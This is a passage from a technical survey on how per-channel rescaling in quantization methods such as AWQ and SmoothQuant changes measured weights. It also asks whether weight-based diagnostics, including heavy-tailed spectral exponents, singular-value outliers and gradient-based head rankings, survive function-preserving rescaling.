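For example, a 4-bit group whose largest weight is 0.70 has levels 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.24 rounds to 0.2, and an activation of 50 turns that error of 0.04 into an output error of 2. With s = 2, the weight becomes 0.48 and rounds to 0.5, the activation becomes 25, and the output error falls to 0.5. This reduction is larger than average because 0.48 happens to be close to a level; on average, s = 2 halves the output error. With s = 4, the weight would become 0.96, the largest in its group, and the spacing would widen to 0.137 for every weight that shares the scale.

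Lin and colleagues tested the derivation by scaling the top 1 percent of channels in OPT-6.7B at 3 bits:

| s | Groups whose spacing changed | Average Δ′/Δ | Average error ratio, scaled channels | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 23.54 |
| 1.25 | 2.8% | 1.005 | 0.804 | 12.87 |
| 1.5 | 4.4% | 1.013 | 0.676 | 12.48 |
| 2 | 8.2% | 1.038 | 0.519 | 11.92 |
| 4 | 21.2% | 1.213 | 0.303 | 12.36 |

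Perplexity rose again at s = 4 because the third assumption failed too often. The spacing changed in about a fifth of the groups and, judging by the averages, roughly doubled there. The scaled channels still became more accurate, but the other channels in those groups had about twice the rounding error.

The ratio predicts the direction of the effect much better than its size. At s = 1.25, the error in the scaled channels fell by only a fifth, but 84 percent of the damage to perplexity disappeared.

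### Searching for the scale

AWQ replaces the fixed 1 percent with a scale for every channel, based on its average activation over a small sample of text:

s_j = (mean |x_j|)^α

Each layer has a single exponent α between 0 and 1. The software tries 20 values and keeps the one that minimizes

‖Q(WS) S⁻¹X − WX‖

where Q rounds the weights and the columns of X are the sample inputs. At α = 0 every s_j is 1 and the layer stays as it was. Lin and colleagues chose this short search because rounding has no useful gradient and training the scales with approximate gradients was unstable. They also clip the largest weights. On OPT-6.7B the full method reached 11.39, the same perplexity as keeping 1 percent of the channels exact.

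AWQ lowered the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 6.66 to 6.24 at 3 bits and from 5.73 to 5.60 at 4 bits, compared with 5.47 without rounding. The benefit varies widely between models. When Sharma and Dobek rounded only the MLP matrices to 4 bits, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B rose by 24.6 percent with plain rounding and 6.3 percent with AWQ. For Mistral-7B, the increases were 1.9 and 1.8 percent.

GPTQ, which rounds one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate, did better than AWQ on both of those models, but it depends more on the calibration sample. In tests by Lin and colleagues, calibrating on medical abstracts and testing on business emails, or the reverse, raised perplexity by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ and by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ.

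### The same rescaling as SmoothQuant, for a different reason

AWQ and SmoothQuant both multiply each column of weights by a factor that grows with the channel's activations. SmoothQuant's formula also divides by a power of the column's largest weight. If every column has the same largest weight, the two rules' factors differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect rounding with a shared scale. In the earlier example, with activations of 64 and 1 and weights of at most 0.25, either rule with α = 1/2 makes the outlier column 8 times as large as the ordinary one.

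*Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) brings the formulas closer still. It writes AWQ's scale as

mean|x_j|^α / mean|w_j|^(1−α)

which is SmoothQuant's formula with averages in place of maxima. This version no longer leaves the layer alone at α = 0. It gives every column the same average weight instead.

SmoothQuant aims to make activations smaller, while AWQ aims to make certain weights larger so that rounding changes them less relative to their size. The smaller activations that result from AWQ bring no benefit at 16 bits. Small groups limit the damage that a very large column does to the weights that share its scale. In results that Jokar collects, 3-bit AWQ without groups gave Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 24.0, compared with the 6.24 that Lin and colleagues report with groups of 128.

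### What AWQ does to measured weights

Before rounding, a model with AWQ scales computes the same function as the original, but its weight matrices can look very different. Suppose one channel's activations are 100 times as large as the others'. With α = 1/2, AWQ makes that channel's weight column 10 times as large relative to the rest. In a square noise matrix whose columns started at equal size, this change alone would produce a singular value five times the largest one expected from the noise. In Llama-7B, for example, AWQ multiplied the super weight by 12.

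However, trained columns don't start out with equal norms. If their norms followed the inverse square-root pattern that Muller and colleagues saw in their single layer, α = 1/2 would enlarge the small columns and make the column norms more even. The weights within a row can still become less even, since Muller and colleagues found that AWQ scales raise the kurtosis within rows. Without the original checkpoint, it is therefore hard to tell whether AWQ made a matrix's spectrum look more or less structured.

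How easily one can undo the scale depends on where the software put its inverse:

- **Query, key, value, gate and up matrices.** The inverse can go into the preceding normalization gain, which costs nothing at run time, as *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) describes. Muller and colleagues found that their own method loses some accuracy when matrices with the same input have to share one set of scales.
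- **Down and output matrices.** The inverse can go into the rows of W_up or W_V. *Fusing pre_quant_scale for NVFP4 AWQ*, a change to NVIDIA's quantization software, does this for the output matrix only if its dimensions match those of the value matrix. It therefore skips models with grouped-query attention.
- **No neighbour that can absorb it.** The model stores the inverse as a separate vector and multiplies the activations by it at run time.

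When the inverse is in the gain, measuring W diag(γ) cancels the AWQ scale, so the result differs from the original only by rounding error. Anyone with the original checkpoint can also recover s by dividing the old gains by the new ones. When W_up and W_down share a scale, multiplying the norm of each W_up row by the norm of the matching W_down column cancels it. If the inverse is stored separately, it has to be multiplied back into the columns before any measurement, and a script that loads only the weight matrices will miss it.

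### Per-channel scales in block formats

Lin and colleagues used integer levels, which are evenly spaced. The argument for AWQ is weaker for the 4-bit floating-point formats MXFP4 and NVFP4.

FP4 levels are farther apart for larger values. Ben David, Meir and Ordentlich (2026), in *OSFP4*, modelled the rounding error by averaging over random shifts of the scale. The average squared error was about 1.1 percent of the squared value for magnitudes between 1.75 and 7 times the block's scale, and a larger fraction outside that range. Doubling a weight that stays within the range also doubles its typical error, so dividing the result by 2 leaves the same typical error as not scaling. AWQ's assumption of a fixed average error holds only for smaller weights, where the levels are evenly spaced.

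The other is that enlarging one channel can coarsen its whole block. Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026), in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, give the standard rule for the scale that 32 neighbouring values share:

Δ = 2^(⌊log₂ max|w|⌋ − 2)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. If the largest weight in a block is 3, then Δ = 0.5 and the available magnitudes are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Multiplying that weight by 1.5 gives 4.5, which doubles Δ to 1. The other 31 weights can then no longer use 0.25 or 0.75. In NVFP4 the scale isn't restricted to powers of two, so the same change would widen the spacing by only about half, and only 15 other weights would share the cost.

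Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-QLoRA*, measured this effect on nine expert matrices from a DeepSeek model, which divides each MLP into many "experts" and sends each token to a few of them. AWQ scales with α = 0.1 raised the MXFP4 error in the weights to 1.79 times that of plain rounding. When each block's scales were replaced by their geometric mean, the ratio was 0.999, so the increase came from differences between channels within a block. The experiment used artificial activation statistics that were more uneven than real ones, so 1.79 is not a realistic size for the effect. AWQ also minimizes output error, which can fall while weight error rises.

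With real activations, AWQ's own search mostly left the weights unscaled. It returned s = 1 for the down matrices of 1,374 of the 1,376 experts in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and α = 0 for 22 of 36 gate-and-up modules in gpt-oss-120b. AWQ's accuracy was within 1.8 points of plain rounding in seven of eight combinations of model and task. In the eighth, it was 7.2 points worse, and Li and colleagues could not determine why. Both models were already in MXFP4 before Li and colleagues merged small fine-tuning updates into them, so the search might scale more of the weights in an ordinary 16-bit model.

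Tests on such a model do show small gains. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats*, rounded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to MXFP4. Its average accuracy on five tests is 73.8 percent without rounding:

| Method | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 72.1% | 70.1% |
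| AWQ | 72.9% | 71.0% |
| SmoothQuant | 72.9% | 71.1% |
| GPTQ | 73.5% | 70.5% |

Perplexity hardly changed with either kind of scaling. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one factor per channel is too coarse to handle differences in magnitude within each group. The factor applies to the whole column, but each row has its own block scales, so a factor that helps one row's block can hurt another's.

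These results are evidence against choosing scales by activation size, but not against per-channel scales in general. Ben David and colleagues choose per-channel scales together with the block scales to bring the values in each NVFP4 group closer together. The 16 values in a group can all have the lowest relative error only if the largest is at most 4 times the smallest, which is rare in language models. Their method had the highest average accuracy of those they compared, including one that rotates within each group. When processing prompts, it ran at 94 to 97 percent of the speed of Nvidia's own NVFP4 version. Part of the slowdown comes from an extra multiplication that some layers need at run time.

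### Released models with AWQ scales

Jokar notes that the Qwen team folded AWQ scales into its 4-bit Qwen3-32B-AWQ checkpoint. The 4-bit weights in gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's release have no AWQ scales folded in.

Users also publish their own quantized versions. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4 AWQ GPTQ* describes a checkpoint made with AWQ scaling followed by GPTQ. The scales for the gate and up matrices are folded into the preceding normalization gain, and those for the down matrix are folded into the up matrix. cloudnathan5's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4a16 AWQ* describes another version of the same model, in which only the weights are rounded, in groups of 16. Comparing the gains or raw spectra of these checkpoints with those of the original Qwen model would partly measure the AWQ scales, even though all three are meant to compute nearly the same function.

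## Tests that rewrite a model and measure it again

You can easily test whether a measure computed from weights depends on how they are scaled by rescaling the model, checking that its outputs have not changed, and computing the measure again. If the measure changes, it depends on more than the function the model computes. It may still be useful, because training favours some weights over others that compute the same function, but patterns that rely on this preference may not hold once someone has rescaled the weights.

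### Flat minima

In the best-known argument of this kind, Dinh and colleagues (2017) challenged the idea that flat minima generalize better. A small example shows how rescaling changes flatness.

Suppose a model with weights u and v outputs uvx and has the loss ½(uv − 1)². The loss is zero whenever uv = 1, and its largest curvature there is u² + v². With u = v = 1, the curvature is 2. With u = 10 and v = 0.1, it is about 100, although both models compute the same function.

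Networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in flatness. Flatness could still correlate with generalization among networks that nobody has rescaled. Researchers responded with flatness measures that rescaling cannot change, such as relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm. Mason-Williams and colleagues recount this history in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* and make the same kind of argument against measures based on singular values.

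### Heavy tails and the exponent α

*Heavy-tailed self-regularization* is a theory of how training changes the eigenvalues λ = σ² of WᵀW. According to the theory, their density in a well-trained layer falls as λ^(−α). This α is unrelated to the exponent in SmoothQuant and AWQ, and it equals *a* + 1, where *a* is the tail exponent used earlier for orthogonal matrices. Values between 2 and 6 should indicate a well-trained layer, values below 2 overfitting, and values above 6 underfitting. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) associate α = 2 with ideal learning.

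The case for α is mainly practical. Computing it requires no training or test data, and Martin and Hinrichs cite earlier work in which α and related measures predicted trends in the accuracy of published image and language models. Their intended users are firms in fields such as advertising or trading, which often have several seemingly good models and find it slow, expensive or risky to test each one. Other researchers have used α to set learning rates and pruning ratios for each layer. Martin and Hinrichs also use statistical mechanics to derive a second condition for ideal learning, and report that it agrees well with α in a small three-layer network and in large published models.

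### One factor for a whole layer

Mason-Williams and colleagues begin with a network W₂ ReLU(W₁x). Multiplying W₁ by b and dividing W₂ by b leaves the output unchanged but multiplies every eigenvalue of W₁ᵀW₁ by b². They prove that this rescaling can raise or lower a layer's Frobenius norm, spectral norm or weighted exponent α̂ = α log λ_max past any chosen positive value. The exponent α doesn't change, because it depends only on ratios between eigenvalues.

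The paper adds that averaging over the two layers leads to the same conclusion, but this is not true of every measure. When b rises, one layer's log norm rises by as much as the other's falls, so their average stays the same. The average of α̂ changes by (α₁ − α₂) log b, where α₁ and α₂ are the exponents of the two layers, so it is invariant only when the exponents are equal.

Per-channel rescaling covers the case that the theorem leaves open. In the same ReLU network, each hidden neuron can be rescaled by its own factor without changing the function. If W₁ is orthogonal, the rescaled matrix has those factors as its singular values, as in the earlier example of tail exponents. The same function can therefore have any α in the supposedly good range or above it, which is an exact counterexample to the idea that α describes the function.

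### Replacing a layer with random weights

Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced the weights of one layer at a time instead of applying per-channel factors. They did this in two ways. *Re-initialization* restores the layer's own weights from before training, and *re-randomization* draws new weights from the same starting distribution. For some layers, this causes little loss of accuracy, and the researchers treat the resulting model as another version of the same function.

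Researchers trained 100 fully connected ReLU networks to recognize handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8 percent. Each layer's average α was between 3.8 and 4.8. Re-initializing any of the three middle layers lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, but re-randomizing any layer reduced it to chance. Both changes spread α over a similarly wide range, so α could not be used to tell the nearly harmless change from the destructive one.

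The rewrites in these tests preserve the networks' function only approximately. Re-initializing the fourth layer preserved it best. The networks then gave the same answer as before on 97 percent of images, but their loss rose by 0.32, so their confidence must have changed considerably. Exact rescaling, by contrast, changes the outputs only by rounding error.

In larger models they re-randomized one matrix at a time. The table gives average accuracy by type of matrix, on image classification for ViT and next-token prediction for the others:

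| Model | Unchanged | Query, key and value | Attention output | First MLP matrix | Second MLP matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 79.1% | 77.8% | 77.5% | 52.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-2 | 39.1% | 36.5% | 35.4% | 34.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-2 Large | 43.9% | 43.6% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 42.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.7% | 41.6% | 42.4% | 32.2% | 41.0% |

The trained matrices in these models have an average α between 3.9 and 4.8. The randomized matrices in the table average between 12 and 34, far outside the good range, although many of the models still work nearly as well as before.

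A defender of α could reasonably reply that a high α is the correct diagnosis for a freshly randomized matrix, which has learned nothing. The model still works because each block only adds to the residual stream, and the other blocks are intact. On this reading, the experiment shows that one layer's α doesn't predict the whole model's accuracy, but α may still detect whether that layer has been trained. This defence doesn't apply to exact rescaling, because the rescaled layer does the same job as before.

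Random matrices with a good α are harder to dismiss. About 17 percent of 10,000 untrained 512 × 512 matrices had an α between 2 and 6. In ResNet-34, an image classifier, 43 percent of the re-randomized downsampling layers had an α in that range, even though re-randomizing one of these layers cut average accuracy from 73.3 to 15.8 percent.

The researchers also trained digit networks with frozen singular values, so that only the singular vectors could change. They fixed α at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20 and found no meaningful difference in accuracy. The group with the highest α reached 90.2 percent, compared with 96.8 percent for ordinary training, so freezing the singular values lowered accuracy.

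The starting weights do affect α. Networks that started with an α above 6 learned the task, and their α fell toward the good range, but networks that started between about 1 and 3 failed to learn. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that trained models tend to have an α between 2 and 6 partly because of standard starting weights and partly because of the optimizer. α would then reflect how a model was trained, as do the gains and norms described earlier.

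One of their experiments shows that the signs of weights, which positive rescaling never changes, can matter to the function. When they gave a re-randomized layer in the digit networks the signs of its original starting weights but kept the new magnitudes, accuracy partly recovered.

### Do spectral studies fold the gains?

Neither Staats and colleagues nor Dewage and colleagues describe folding the normalization gains into the weights before computing singular values, so their outlier counts may partly reflect differences in column scale that the gains offset.

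Staats and colleagues found more outliers in query matrices than in attention-output matrices. Folding the normalization gains into the weights changes the query matrices but not the attention-output matrices, so it could widen or narrow this difference. Comparing W_Q with a W_K of the same shape is safer because they share a gain, although that gain can affect their spectra differently.

Staats and colleagues also report that small singular values become important during fine-tuning. When they removed the smallest tenth from BERT before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions, its final accuracy stayed within the error bars, but removing them after fine-tuning lowered accuracy sharply. The difference between the two runs is real, but which singular values are smallest depends on the scaling. A direction can have a small singular value in the stored matrix just because the gain makes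 its inputs large.

Dewage and colleagues also examined individual channels, flagging a column of W_Q, W_K or W_V, or a row of W_O, if its length was more than four standard deviations above the average. In Llama-2-7B, they flagged the query column for channel 2533 in all 32 layers, the key column in 12 and the value column in only one. They suggest that such persistent channels are privileged routes for communication between layers.

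Column lengths alone are not conclusive, because a long column with a small gain may contribute very little. The ratio of query to value column lengths is better evidence, because their shared gain cancels. The rows of W_O are better evidence still, because no per-channel rescaling can lengthen just one row. The row for channel 1512 stood out in all 32 layers. In BERT, the row for channel 308 stood out in 8 of 12 layers. Wei and colleagues found a peak in the gain at this channel, and Bondarenko and colleagues found activation outliers there.

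Dewage and colleagues' table of large entries appears to contain the wrong numbers. For the query matrices of Llama-3-8B, it lists 49,133 entries above four standard deviations. That is almost exactly the average of 1,535 outlier singular values per layer multiplied by the model's 32 layers, and the figures for the other matrices match in the same way. In a separate experiment that set all such query entries to zero, they report 883,337 entries.

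Gaussian noise would produce about 34,000 entries that large, or about 770,000 if half its columns were three times as large as the rest. Uneven column scales could therefore explain most of the excess. An equally large count in a folded matrix would be stronger evidence of learned structure.

The removal experiments show that the threshold is a poor guide to importance in value matrices. Zeroing 7,013 singular values below the threshold, about a fifth of those in Llama-3-8B's value matrices, cut accuracy on MMLU (a broad knowledge test) from 66.0 to 25.4 percent, which is chance level. Removing 47,676 from the output matrices lowered accuracy by only 5.4 points.

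### Shuffling the entries of a matrix

Randomly shuffling all the entries of a matrix and recomputing its singular values can show whether a few large entries are enough to produce an outlier singular value. Shuffling preserves the largest weight, kurtosis and Frobenius norm, but not the arrangement of the entries. If the outlier survives, the entries' values alone can produce it, whereas an outlier that disappears depended on where the entries were.

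Martin and Hinrichs discuss *correlation traps*, large eigenvalues that remain after this kind of shuffle, as a sign of non-ideal learning. Dewage and colleagues recommend comparing their large-entry patterns with shuffled and untrained controls but leave that comparison to future work.

A full shuffle of a matrix's entries has two weaknesses. It preserves the average entry, and a nonzero average can create an outlier even when no entry is large. It also removes differences in scale between columns, so an outlier caused by a single rescaled column disappears, and a researcher might mistake that outlier for learned structure.

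Two variations help. Shuffling each column separately preserves the column scales. Flipping the sign of each entry at random preserves the size of every entry, and with it the scales of both rows and columns, but removes any average. The table gives the largest singular value under each control for the earlier 4096 × 4096 noise matrix with standard deviation 0.02, whose random range ends at 2.56:

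| What was added to the noise | Before | All entries shuffled | Each column shuffled | Signs flipped at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single weight of 2.56 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 0.000625 added to every entry | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 2.56 |
| A checkerboard of +0.000625 and −0.000625 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| One column multiplied by 3 | 4.07 | 2.56 | 4.07 | 4.07 |

Only the sign flip separates the two patterns spread over the whole matrix from the two outliers caused by the sizes of particular entries. Comparing the sign flip's results with those of the full shuffle then separates the outlier caused by a single weight from the one caused by a rescaled column.

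### Gradients and attention heads

When rescaling makes a weight larger, it makes that weight's gradient smaller, and vice versa. Engineers often use gradient size to decide which parts of a model to remove, and Kim tested whether rescaling changes those decisions.

The main tests covered 66 combinations of layer and matrix pair in text classifiers with 12 heads per layer. For each head, Kim multiplied the query matrix by a factor between 0.125 and 10 and divided the key matrix by it, or did the same with the value and output matrices. No prediction changed. But when Kim ranked the heads' importance by gradient size before and after rescaling, the median overlap between the two top-three lists was only one head.

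The reason is simple. If the squared gradient norms of the two matrices in a pair are A and B, then after rescaling by c the head's squared score is

Ac² + B/c²

This has a minimum of 2√(AB) but no maximum, so a suitable factor can make any head rank above any other. Kim proves that rescaling can produce every possible ranking of the heads if both gradients of each head are nonzero. In one DistilBERT layer, Kim reversed the order of all 12 heads without changing any predictions.

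Rescaling can change which attention heads are pruned, and this can greatly affect accuracy. Kim took ELECTRA, a text classifier with 95.18 percent accuracy on film-review sentiment, and made a rescaled copy that gave the same predictions. Kim then removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from the 144 in each version. The original's accuracy fell to 50.92 percent, close to chance, while the copy still scored 94.84 percent. The two sets of removed heads differed by only four heads, but the original lost every head in its last layer, while the copy kept two there.

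The public checkpoint collapsed and the rescaled copy did not, so the test shows that the ranking depends on scaling. It does not show that the original scaling gives better rankings.

Kim proposes several remedies:

| Remedy | What it requires | Which changes leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each head and measure the change in the logits | One forward pass per head | Any change that leaves each head's contribution the same |
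| Multiply the weight norm by the gradient norm | The usual gradients | One factor per matrix in a head |
| Balance the two norms before taking gradients | No extra gradients | One factor per matrix in a head |
| Divide squared gradients by their average over examples | Gradients for each example | Nearly any scaling, if the constant added to the divisor is small |
| Take the gradient with respect to the product of the two matrices, among matrices of the same rank | Solving small linear systems | Any invertible mixing of the channels between them |

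The first three remedies picked the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests. They are therefore consistent, but not necessarily good at choosing heads. Kim notes that balancing makes both versions of a model lose the same heads, but removing those heads can still ruin the model.

### Whether this matters for published checkpoints

Kim deliberately uses extreme factors, up to 10. The factors that balance the heads of the eight public checkpoints are much closer to 1, from 0.918 to 1.055 for query-key pairs and from 0.837 to 1.077 for value-output pairs. Fine-tuning DistilBERT for three epochs barely changed the imbalance.

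Factors this close to 1 can change a ranking only where the scores are close. If both matrices of a balanced head have equally large gradients, a factor of 0.837 changes the score by about 3 percent. If one gradient is much larger than the other, the change can reach about 20 percent.

Another of Kim's experiments supports this. Kim took a RoBERTa model that judges whether two sentences mean the same thing and removed the 28 attention heads with the largest gradients in four rounds. The public checkpoint and its balanced version both ended at 68.63 percent accuracy, while the strongly rescaled version ended at 82.11 percent.

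But even moderate rescaling can matter. With factors between 0.5 and 2, the two versions of the same RoBERTa model differed in accuracy by 17.9 points after the heads with the smallest gradients were removed. For a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews, the gap was under half a point.

So the problem is probably small for ranking whole heads in an unmodified checkpoint, at least for models like these eight. Single channels may be less balanced than whole heads, and folded-in quantization scales can be much larger. AWQ's factor of 12 for Llama-7B's super weight exceeds even Kim's extreme range.

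### The local learning coefficient

Some measures do pass the test. The *local learning coefficient* describes a minimum by how much room there is around it rather than by its curvature. Let V(ε) be the volume of all weight settings near the trained one whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ constant · ε^λ

and the exponent λ (no longer an eigenvalue) is the coefficient. If the loss rises like a bowl in all d directions, λ is d/2. Directions in which the loss stays flat lower it.

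For the two-weight model at the start of this section, the settings with a loss below ε form a strip around the curve uv = 1. The width of the strip is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. λ is the same at u = v = 1 and at u = 10, v = 0.1, although the curvature is 50 times as large at the second point. In general, rescaling multiplies volumes by a fixed number, which changes the constant in front of the power of ε but not the exponent λ.

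Folding also leaves the coefficient λ unchanged, even though it removes parameters. A layer with a gain γ and a weight w that must satisfy γw = 2 has λ = 1/2, and so does the folded layer, whose single weight must equal 2.

For a real network, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises. Rescaling can change this estimate even though it leaves λ itself unchanged, because a random step of 0.01 changes a weight of 10 by 0.1 percent and a weight of 0.1 by 10 percent. Lau, Furman and colleagues tested their estimator from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) on rescaled ReLU networks and found that the estimates stayed essentially the same.

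The coefficient captures a different property from the spectral measures. It requires data and many gradient evaluations. In its basic form, it gives one number for the whole model, so it can't identify which channels or singular values are important.
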